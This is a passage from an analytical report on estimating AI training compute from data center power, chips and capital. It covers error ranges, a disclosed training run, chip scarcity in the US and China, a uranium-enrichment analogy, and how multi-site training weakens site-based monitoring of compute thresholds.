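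Epoch AI applies the same $38 billion per gigawatt to every site, whatever chips it holds, which can hide large differences in computing speed. It estimates that each 79 MW building at Google's Omaha site cost $3 billion. The first building, which opened in 2024, has an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which probably opened in June 2026, has about 111,000 because its chips are newer. Someone who knew only a building's cost or power would also need its opening date to tell the two apart.

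Rented chips need a different formula, because the developer pays by the hour:

training compute = spending ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

SemiAnalysis puts a GB200 at $1.86 an hour for a large cloud company that owns it and $4.00 at retail. At 35 percent utilisation, $1 billion would pay for 3.4×10^27 FLOP at the lower price and 1.6×10^27 at the higher one. An observer who knows exactly what a developer spent, but not the hourly price, could therefore misestimate the compute by a factor of two.

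The 90-day example would cost about $1.9 billion at the owner's rate. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data center costs $8.5 billion a year, or $2.1 billion for 90 days. The two figures are close, but they are not independent because Epoch takes its server costs from SemiAnalysis. Epoch's yearly figure rises to about $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

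### How large the errors are

The range below for each input is meant to contain the true value about 80 percent of the time, for a site known to have hosted a large run. Epoch has measured only the first input. The other ranges are judgements based on the evidence in this section.

| Input | Plausible range | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 0.71–1.4 GW | 1.4 |
| IT power per chip | 1.7–2.5 kW | 1.2 |
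| FLOP/s per chip, 8-bit | 4.3–5.8×10^15 | 1.15 |
| Share of chips in the run | 10–100% | 3.2 |
| Duration | 30–270 days | 3 |
| Utilisation | 15–50% | 1.8 |

An error factor of 3 means that the true value could be three times the middle of the range or a third of it. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel out, so multiplying all six factors would exaggerate the total. The usual method is to add the squares of their logarithms:

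ln(combined factor) = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln f₆)²]

The three hardware inputs together make the estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.5. The three inputs that describe how the hardware is used make it uncertain by a factor of 5.5, and all six together by about 5.8. Knowing exactly how the hardware is used would therefore reduce the uncertainty from about 5.8 to 1.5, whereas perfect hardware data would reduce it only to 5.5.

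For the 1 GW site, this gives a range of 2.8×10^26 to 9.3×10^27 FLOP, with a middle value of 1.6×10^27. The worked example is four times the middle value because it assumes that one run uses every chip and that utilisation is fairly high.

The calculation is rough. The inputs may be related, since a developer that commits a whole site to one run has more reason to raise its utilisation, and that would widen the range. But the combined factor of 5.8 would be about 9 at the 90 percent level, which is similar to the margins Epoch AI uses for individual models. Its *Estimation* gives the best-documented figures a 90 percent interval of a factor of 3 either way, less certain ones a factor of 10, and speculative ones, such as GPT-4's training compute, a factor of 31.

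Hardware estimates are less certain where the chips are unknown. Epoch's interval for Huawei's Horinger site is about a factor of two either way. Using a hardware uncertainty factor of 2 instead of 1.5 would raise the combined uncertainty factor only from 5.8 to 6.3.

How much these errors matter depends on the threshold. The bottom of the range is 28 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so if a 1 GW site hosted a large run, the run almost certainly exceeded that threshold. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP, the same evidence would not be enough to tell whether the run exceeded it.

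### Why use is hard to pin down

The size of a training run depends on what share of the available compute it gets. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could have done about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. It could also have done one run about 70 times as large. Runs don't always grow with budgets, either. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its yearly spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

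**Duration.** Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with faster chips and better algorithms. This argument is about commercial developers. A state with few chips that wanted to stay unnoticed might accept a much longer run.

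**Utilisation.** The standard measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP needed per token ÷ the chips' maximum FLOP/s

The developer knows how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) its chips handle each second, but an outsider does not. Power draw is an unreliable substitute, because a chip that is waiting for its memory can draw power as if it were busy while its model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of its peak computing speed used to train the model, falls.

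Published MFU values vary widely. Epoch considers 30 to 50 percent typical of large runs, while Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent. MFU also changes between training stages. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on a small model, reports about 21 percent in pre-training, 8 percent in the next stage and less than 10 percent after that.

Some of the variation comes from whether people count repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 chips with a reported MFU of 26 percent, which rose to 33 percent once the repeated work was included. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, lets developers leave this work out. For a run like this one, a monitor that measured the work at the chips would get a total about a quarter higher than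 that of a developer who left it out, even if neither made a mistake.

### A test against a disclosed run

In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection published enough detail about its model Beam to test the method. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, a newer version of the GB200.

There are two ways to calculate the total, and the Commission accepts either if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. One counts the operations that the model needs:

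training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, and the smaller number belongs in the formula. With 23.8 trillion tokens, the total is 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters would make the total 21 times too high.

The other way starts from the hardware. Reflection gives each chip's maximum speed as 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format it mainly used, and reports an average MFU of 18 percent and a goodput of 77 percent. Goodput is the share of the 21.9 days that contributed to the finished model. The rest of the time went to restarts, lost work and other uses of the cluster.

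6,144 × 2.25×10^15 × 1.89 million seconds × 0.18 × 0.77 = 3.6×10^24 FLOP

The two totals differ by 8 percent, so the accounting is consistent. Their agreement is a weak test of accuracy, though, because Reflection measured MFU by counting operations in the same way.

An outsider would not have had these details. Suppose an analyst had counted the chips correctly and then used the assumptions from the 1 GW example. The estimate would have been 8.4×10^25 FLOP, 25 times too high. Three wrong assumptions multiply to make that error:

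- 90 days instead of 21.9 (a factor of 4.1)
- 8-bit speed instead of 16-bit (2.2)
- 35 percent utilisation instead of about 13 percent, which is what the operation count implies (2.7)

The error ranges do somewhat better. Scaled to Beam's 6,144 chips, they run from about 3.6×10^24 to 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and the true figure falls just below that. One run can't show whether the ranges are too narrow in general. Reflection is also a newcomer, and its cluster restarted 103 times during pre-training, typically losing about an hour each time. Goodput rose from 73 to 92 percent after a set of fixes was made for the last fifth of the run. A more experienced developer would probably get closer to the 35 percent in the example.

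Beam also shows how chips can sit idle or do other work inside a training cluster. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight to replace failed chips and run less important jobs. An inspector who counted every chip in those racks would have found 6,912, while the training run used 6,144 at a time.

### Number formats

A GB200 can do 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 5×10^15 with less precise 8-bit numbers and 10×10^15 with 4-bit numbers. At the same utilisation, the 1 GW example would come to 3.3×10^27, 6.5×10^27 or 1.3×10^28 FLOP respectively. The newer GB300 is no faster at 8 or 16 bits but reaches 15×10^15 FLOP/s at 4 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

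The Commission and Epoch both count every operation equally, whatever its number format. This keeps the rule simple, but a developer who switches from 8-bit to 4-bit training could double the FLOP count without getting a better model. The developer could also stay under a threshold by using 16-bit numbers, though each operation would then take about twice as long. Reflection used 16-bit numbers for a large run in 2026, so 8-bit training should not be taken for granted. Observing the building from outside would not have revealed that choice.

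### Training that looks like serving users

After pre-training Beam, Reflection trained it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the training system adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same kind of work as answering a user.

This stage ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips and produced over 100 million attempts. For each chip updating the model, 3.9 to 5.4 chips were running it, so about 80 to 84 percent of the chips were doing inference. A monitor who assumed that all inference served customers would have missed most of the computing used for this training.

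Reinforcement learning used about 294,000 chip-days, against 135,000 for pre-training. If the chips did as much useful arithmetic per day in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, the two stages together took 1.06×10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. If they did half as much in reinforcement learning, the total was 7×10^24 FLOP, well below it. Chip counts and dates alone therefore aren't enough to determine whether such a model exceeds the threshold.

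Synthetic data, which one model produces to train another, raise a similar problem. The Commission counts the compute used to generate them if they are private, including data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data does not count, and neither does the compute used to train a parent model for distillation.

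Generating training data can take little compute. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers used 6,145 H100-hours to generate a whole training set, or about 4.4×10^21 FLOP at an assumed 20 percent utilisation. That is less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. The figure leaves out the calls they made to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to train their data-generating models. Those calls ran on Google's chips alongside other users' requests, so even a complete record of the researchers' own cluster would not have included them.

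### What the FLOP can buy

A FLOP count becomes a rougher guide to capability as algorithms improve, and estimates of how fast they improve differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that estimates improvement by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' test scores with their training compute and gives a central estimate of a factor of 6 a year. For models with the best algorithms of their time, its estimate is a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

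These averages may not apply to small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) divides the gains in pre-training over about a decade into three parts:

- a factor of 352 from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models
- a factor of 3.7 from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data
- a factor of 2.6 from everything that works equally well at any scale

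The first two grow with the size of the run, and the 352 figure is for a run of about 10^22 FLOP. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the scale-independent part of efficiency growth at only about 9 percent a year, while a more conventional estimate implies that efficiency grows 2.7 times a year. If the lower figure is right, developers who stay below a low threshold would benefit less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. The finding covers only pre-training, though, and small models can also improve through distillation and reinforcement learning.

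The disagreement matters more the longer a limit lasts. If training efficiency doubled every year, 10^26 FLOP of training in three years' time would achieve as much as 8×10^26 FLOP today. If it grew sixfold every year, the same training would achieve as much as 2.2×10^28 FLOP today. These results differ by a factor of 27, almost as wide as the whole range of estimates for the 1 GW site.

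## How the three inputs compare, and why the scarcest one matters most

Analysts can convert power, chips or capital into FLOP, but none of the three rates well on all five questions about a signal. The ratings below are judgements for a large site or company that is not trying to hide.

| Question | Power | Chips | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Good: large sites and their cooling equipment are visible from above | Fair: factories know their output, but a server looks like any other once boxed | Fair: listed companies must report spending, but states and private companies need not |
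| How much is there? | Good: estimates of IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4 | Fair: world totals are reasonable, but owners' shares are rough | Fair: audited totals also cover spending unrelated to AI |
| Whose is it? | Fair: permits often name the developer, but tenants may be secret | Poor: resale and front companies hide the real owner | Good: accounts and loan documents name the parties |
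| What is it used for? | Fair: a fast meter on site may pick up the rhythm of training | Poor: the same chips train models and serve users | Poor: published totals rarely separate the two |
| How soon does it show? | Good: land clearing comes months before operation | Fair: factories see chips early, but outsiders see quarterly sales | Good: companies often sign loans and leases before building |

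Outsiders have the least evidence about how computing power is used. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a know-your-customer scheme, which would require sellers to check who their customers are.

An observer with figures for all three inputs would usually get the wrong answer by averaging the results, because a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

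### The smallest of three numbers

A chip does nothing without electricity, and a powered building does nothing without chips. The number of chips that an actor can run is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

chips that can run = min(chips owned, IT power ÷ IT power per chip, investment ÷ cost per installed chip)

Suppose a company owns 1 million GB200s, each rated at 1,200 W, but has only 500 MW of IT power. Each chip needs about 2.09 kW, including its share of the server and network equipment. At Epoch AI's prices, the company has spent about $60 billion: $54 billion on servers and networks and $6 billion on buildings. At the same prices, an installed chip costs about $79,000, including its share of the building.

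| What the observer knows | Calculation | Most chips it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Direct count | 1,000,000 |
| Capital | $60 billion ÷ $79,000 | 760,000 |
| Power | 500 MW ÷ 2.09 kW | 240,000 |

All three figures are correct upper limits, but only the power figure is close to what the company can do, because power is its scarcest input and so sets the limit. An analyst who relied on the chip count would overestimate the company's capacity about fourfold, and one who relied on its accounts would overestimate it about threefold.

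The limit of 240,000 is not quite fixed. Chips generally do more computing per watt at lower speeds, so a company with spare chips could run more of them slowly and get somewhat more computing from its 500 MW.

Measurement error can also change which input is most useful to watch, so watching the scarcest one works best when an observer can measure it about as well as the others. For example, an observer might estimate that a site has enough power for 300,000 chips, to within a factor of 1.4, and that it holds 250,000 chips, to within a factor of 2. Chips are probably the scarcer input, but the power estimate gives the tighter limit because its upper end is 420,000 chips, while the upper end of the chip estimate is 500,000.

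### What each shortage means for a pause

If power is the limiting input, new construction gives early warning. An actor can't expand much without a bigger grid connection or its own generators, and both usually take months to build in the open. The danger is chips already in storage, since the company in the example could switch on the other three quarters of its chips if it found another 1.6 GW.

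It might find some of that power by shutting down other work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to computing other than AI. But Cottier and Bye note that modern AI servers tend to pack more than ten times as much power into the same space as the industry average, so an ordinary data center converted to AI would probably need new cooling equipment, which a satellite might see.

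New chips can also raise a site's capacity without any new power. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every 7 months. At those rates, each megawatt at the record-holding site supports about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, an increase that a monitor tracking only power would miss.

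If chips are scarce, factories and shipments are the most important things to monitor. Spare power reveals little, because an actor can finish its buildings and then wait for chips, and little changes on the outside when they arrive. The roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in storage in Hong Kong would need about 850 MW of IT power, nearly as much as Colossus 2 has. If buildings with that much power were already standing, shipping the chips to them would be the last step clearly visible from outside.

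If capital is the scarcest input, fundraising is the first visible sign of expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's TPU systems before most of the equipment arrived, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the first on a platform meant to support more than 20 GW of equipment for several developers through 2028. Such fundraising gives early notice of a large expansion, but it doesn't show where the equipment will go or how much of the computing will be used for training.

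Money is also the input least likely to hold back a government. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, an amount a large state could hide in its defence budget.

For an actor that already has large data centers, none of these shortages would prevent a violation. Colossus 2 could do 10^26 FLOP in about two days if all its chips worked on one run at 30 percent utilisation. At such a site, a monitor could use the scarcest input to estimate how large a violation could be, but would have to watch what the chips are doing to detect one. The scarcest input is more useful to know for actors that still lack the capacity to break the rule, because it is what they would have to acquire.

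### The United States: power, chips or money?

Analysts disagree about which input is scarcest in the United States, partly because they are describing different years. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* argues that energy production now holds AI back, since anyone with enough money can buy chips. In a simple simulator on a Stanford course page, energy also becomes the bottleneck when a user sets chip production to grow by more than 80 percent a year, which the page describes as roughly what happened in 2025 and 2026.

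The simulator is a teaching tool, so its result depends on the growth rates the user picks. It also compares how fast inputs grow, not how much of each there is, so an input that will eventually become scarce may still be plentiful today. In October, late deliveries of capacity lowered Microsoft's spending forecast. Those delays are better evidence because they suggest a shortage of finished, powered buildings.

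Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis takes the opposite view. He said in a March 2026 interview that expanding power in the United States would not be a problem and that ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, would be the main constraint by 2030. He expected a severe memory shortage before then. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) reports that demand for the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips has already caused memory shortages across several industries.

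Patel also argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Old chips normally lose value as faster ones arrive, so a rise would be a strong sign that computing is scarce. It would not show whether the shortage is caused by chips or power, because an H100 that is running already has an electricity supply.

The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data center demand by 2030, and puts the investment needed at nearly $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that need to raise a lot of money to grow, so they are likely to see financing as the main problem.

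Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. Investors financed Anthropic's expansion when the company was much smaller, and its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. But much of the lending depended on support from Google and Broadcom, and large companies can't guarantee other companies' debts indefinitely. In June, Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or use savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

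Chips (especially their memory) and powered buildings both seem scarcer than money in the United States. It is hard to say which of the two is scarcer. The most useful evidence would be a count of chips unused for lack of power and of powered halls empty for lack of chips, but no such count seems to be public.

Which input is scarcest may matter less for American companies than the argument suggests, because a well-run company orders chips to match the power it expects to have. Estimates from power and from chips should then roughly agree. Epoch AI relies on this when it converts the total data center power that OpenAI disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The inputs are likely to be most mismatched where a government has cut off one of them, as the United States has tried to do with China's access to chips.

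### China: plenty of power, too few chips

Most of the evidence on China suggests that chips are the limiting input. Cottier and Bye describe Huawei as using abundant energy but lagging behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency. An estimate of Horinger's computing capacity based on power alone would therefore have been far too high.

Memory is currently the tightest step in the chip supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and projects that this will fall to 11 times in 2028. If the gap narrows this way, Huawei's main problem would begin to shift from how many chips it can make to how fast each one is. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030.

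A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells chips itself, so the claim is weak evidence against Epoch's estimates.

Some Chinese developers may have enough chips even during a national shortage. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned site with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, compared with about 113,000 older Ascend chips running at Horinger. If a favoured company or state project gets first claim on Huawei's output, it could build a large cluster while everyone else waits. A monitor would therefore need to know who receives the chips as well as how many China makes.

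The scarcest input could also change quickly. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues for keeping the export controls and calculates that exporting 3 million H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Running all of those chips would take more than 4 GW of IT power. China generates plenty of electricity, but it might not have enough finished AI data centers, in which case data center construction would become the main thing to monitor.

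### What happened with uranium enrichment

Monitors have lost a power signal before, in uranium enrichment. Making uranium for a bomb means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, and the first large plants did this by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of barriers. By 1945, the American plant at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the nuclear security researcher R. Scott Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

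Almost all of that electricity becomes heat. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, examined thermal images of another American diffusion plant, at Portsmouth, Ohio, which typically drew about 1,000 MW. Its hot roofs were clearly visible, even though each pixel was 120 metres wide. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, studied the same plant and found that in clear weather, for most of the year, such images would very likely show that it was operating.

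Centrifuges removed this signal because they separate the isotopes by spinning the gas, which takes roughly a tenth of the energy for the same amount of enrichment.

| Plant | Method | Power | In Landsat thermal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, United States | Diffusion | About 1,000 MW | Clearly visible |
| Lanzhou, China | Diffusion | About 86 MW | Not visible in 1989, but possibly switched off |
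| Kahuta, Pakistan | Centrifuge | 0.1–0.5 MW | Too small to monitor |

Zhang and von Hippel estimated the power figures for Lanzhou and Kahuta. Energy efficiency explains only part of the difference between the plants. By Zhang and von Hippel's figures, a diffusion plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would need an average of only 1.5 MW. But diffusion takes thousands of stages to reach weapons grade, which favours very large plants, while centrifuges can do it in 30 or 40. According to *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, a centrifuge plant drawing about 200 kW and covering about 500 square metres would be very hard to find by satellite.

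This history supports the minimum argument. Once a bomb programme could run on so little electricity, power no longer limited it, so watching power revealed very little. Specialised parts and expertise became more useful to watch. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* argues that even these are no longer scarce enough. He estimates that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a small centrifuge plant for as little as $20 million. He concludes that controls on technology will be inadequate and that governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons. If he is right, no input is scarce, and the minimum argument leaves a monitor with nothing useful to observe.

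AI has not reached that point, because nobody can make frontier chips with a few dozen technicians. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chip production. Power is a less reliable signal, because a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 15 MW of IT power under the assumptions of the 1 GW example. That is far less than Portsmouth used, but at least 30 times as much as Kahuta used.

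That requirement is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3. Together, these would reduce the power needed for that ability tenfold in about 18 months. The largest data centers keep growing anyway, because developers use the efficiency gains to train bigger models. Someone secretly training a model banned by a pause would not need to match them, and could use the gains to build a smaller site.

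Only those who can get new chips benefit from gains in chip efficiency. A treaty that tracked every new chip would therefore keep power useful as a signal for longer, though it would not slow progress in algorithms.

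## How training across several sites weakens monitoring by site

In multi-site training, a developer spreads one run over several data centers, each of which may be far too small to do the run alone. An estimate based on one site's power therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the size of the run. The earlier 1 GW example assumed that a run used between 10 and 100 percent of the chips at a site, but a run that used all the chips at five equal sites would use 500 percent of one site's chips.

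### Why developers spread a run out

Developers would split training across several sites mainly because it is hard to get enough power at one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, who said that some locations could readily supply 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Grid connection requests of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. Smaller amounts are easier to find. Epoch lists 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, or about 10 GW in total, though their owners might not agree to supply it.

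Microsoft gives the same reason for linking its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says land and power made it necessary to spread the work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

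Reliability is another reason to train across several sites. When all the chips work in step, one failure can stall the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. A single group of chips spent 58 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 percent for eight loosely connected groups. Developers therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to train this way, and a monitor can't treat the practice as a sign of evasion.

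### Staying in step or exchanging rarely

Both main forms of multi-site training give each site a complete copy of the model and a different share of the data. They differ in how often the sites exchange results.

In synchronous training, the sites exchange results after every batch of data and all make the same update, just as the chips within one data center do. The model is therefore no worse than one trained at a single site. But the chips may have to wait for the exchange, which is why companies link the sites with dedicated optical fibre.

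Epoch AI calculated what it would take to do a 10 GW training run synchronously across 23 sites on a 4,800 km network. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and take about 100 times as much compute to train as Grok 4. Each batch would take nearly five seconds, and the links would need to carry 6 million gigabits a second to complete an exchange between sites in about 0.22 seconds. Waiting for these exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

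Low-communication training lets the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, then sends only the total change in its parameters. The system averages the changes from all sites, and each site continues from the result. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's creators allowed up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

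Later versions of DiLoCo also reduce the time sites spend waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, and Decoupled DiLoCo merges whichever updates have arrived, so a slow site doesn't delay the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) requires the copies of the model to stay close, but not to become identical at each exchange.

### How much data the sites exchange

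Consider a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. One complete exchange is:

10^12 parameters × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 terabits

If each training step takes 10 seconds, the average bandwidth depends on how often the sites exchange updates:

| Exchange | Calculation | Average bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 terabits ÷ 10 seconds | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| Every 100 steps | 16 terabits ÷ 1,000 seconds | 16 Gbit/s |
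| Every 100 steps, with 4 bits per parameter | 4 terabits ÷ 1,000 seconds | 4 Gbit/s |

A standard optical channel carries 800 Gbit/s, and one pair of fibres can carry 64 channels. Exchanging data at every step would fill two channels, while exchanging it every 100 steps would use 2 percent of one.

This arithmetic leaves out several things, including the number of sites. Traffic depends on that number because each site has to send its own update and receive the combined result. For the usual method, in which the sites pass data around a ring, Douillard, Rush and colleagues multiply the total by 2(N − 1)/N, where N is the number of sites. The factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight.

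The table also assumes that data flows continuously. If the chips stop computing during each exchange and the pause can take at most 5 percent of a 10-second step, all 16 terabits must cross in half a second, which requires 32 Tbit/s. Plain DiLoCo has the same problem because it reduces total traffic but not the peak, while Streaming DiLoCo reduces both.

The simple sum can be far off. For a model with 5 billion parameters and one exchange a second, it gives 80 Gbit/s. Using simulations at Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues calculate that eight data centers would need 198 Gbit/s, about 2.5 times as much, to keep their chips computing 95 percent of the time. With Decoupled DiLoCo and 4-bit updates, the same data centers would need 0.84 Gbit/s.

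Developers can't shrink the updates indefinitely. In Google's tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, cutting them from 16 bits per value to 4 raised the model's prediction error by 0.09 percent, but cutting them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 km of fibre and found that a small task needed 5 bits per value, while a small language model early in its training worked with one. How many bits a large model needs late in training is still unknown.

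The distance between sites adds little delay to training. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, a tiny part of a 10-second training step.

### What developers have done so far

Developers have already trained several leading models across more than one data center. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, but note that the distances between the data centers are not public. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 across buildings. Epoch AI suspects it used two to four buildings close together. If so, a monitor could still have treated them as one campus.

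Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are much farther apart. Microsoft announced the link between them in November 2025 and said it had deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for its AI network. It did not name a model trained across the two sites in the announcement, and it did not describe the first Wisconsin facility as fully operational until June 2026. The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft intends to train models across both sites, but not that it had already done so.

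| Run or test | Date | Model size | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion parameters | Several continents, over the internet |
| Nvidia test | May 2025 | 340 billion parameters | Two data centers 1,000 km apart |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | Published April 2026 | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion parameters | A network of contributors, over the internet |

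Google's test is the clearest demonstration that data centers in distant regions can train a model together without special links. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the regions exchanged data at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections between data centers can generally provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. But the model was small. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, training it would have taken about 1.7×10^22 FLOP, or 1/30,000 of Grok 4's training compute.

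INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B come from a different kind of project, in which many contributors pool their chips. Kryś and colleagues call training across several sites decentralised when no central body coordinates it, and distributed when one organisation runs all the sites. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest finished pre-training runs over the internet had used 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 FLOP, around a thousandth of the compute used for frontier models. Covenant-72B, which was still in training at the time, would have taken about 6×10^23 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, the top of that range.

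Training runs over the internet have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch doubts that internet projects will collect enough chips to do so this decade. The largest active network it found had about one three-hundredth of the useful computing speed of Microsoft's Atlanta site.

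Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Most of its computing goes to generating attempts at tasks, as it did for Beam, and that needs little communication between sites. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, used more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines to generate attempts.

### What the separation costs

Low-communication training generally needs more compute to produce an equally good model. Drawing on experiments by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss kept growing at that rate, N sites would need this many times as much compute as one:

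extra compute factor = 1.5^(ln N ÷ ln 8)

That is about 1.8 for 23 sites and 6 for 10,000. Ten thousand sites is far outside the range of the experiments, and Epoch offers the estimate of 6 only as a naive extrapolation.

Google's results look better. With eight groups of chips, a model with 9 billion parameters averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training. But these scores change too little with compute to rule out a loss like the one Epoch describes. When Google gave a smaller model ten times as much data, its text average rose by 6.7 points, so a 1.5-fold cut in compute might lower it by only about one point. Going from eight groups to sixteen lowered the smaller model's image score from 37.6 to 33.6, although the researchers expect a smaller drop in larger models.

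Time lost to communication is easier to measure. INTELLECT-1's contributors typically trained for 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for seven, so they were computing about 84 percent of the time. Covenant-72B raised this to 94.5 percent by compressing its updates 146-fold, as Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

These losses would slow a determined state but not stop it. They also make a FLOP limit slightly stricter for anyone using low-communication training, because the same number of operations produces a weaker model.

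### Which rules fail and which survive

A threshold for each building or site is the easiest rule to defeat. Suppose a treaty requires monitoring of every data center above 100 MW, and a company owns six of 80 MW each. The company has 480 MW in total, but none of its sites is covered. A developer could end up in this position without trying to avoid monitoring, by building wherever power was available.

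Lowering the registration threshold for clusters helps only up to a point. Rahman used a simulator to estimate that a well-funded developer could exceed existing training thresholds with clusters too small for any proposed registration rule. The simulator extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and simulated efficiency falls sharply as the number of sites grows. Finding one of the clusters might not be enough, since an inspector would still have to show that it was part of a larger training run.

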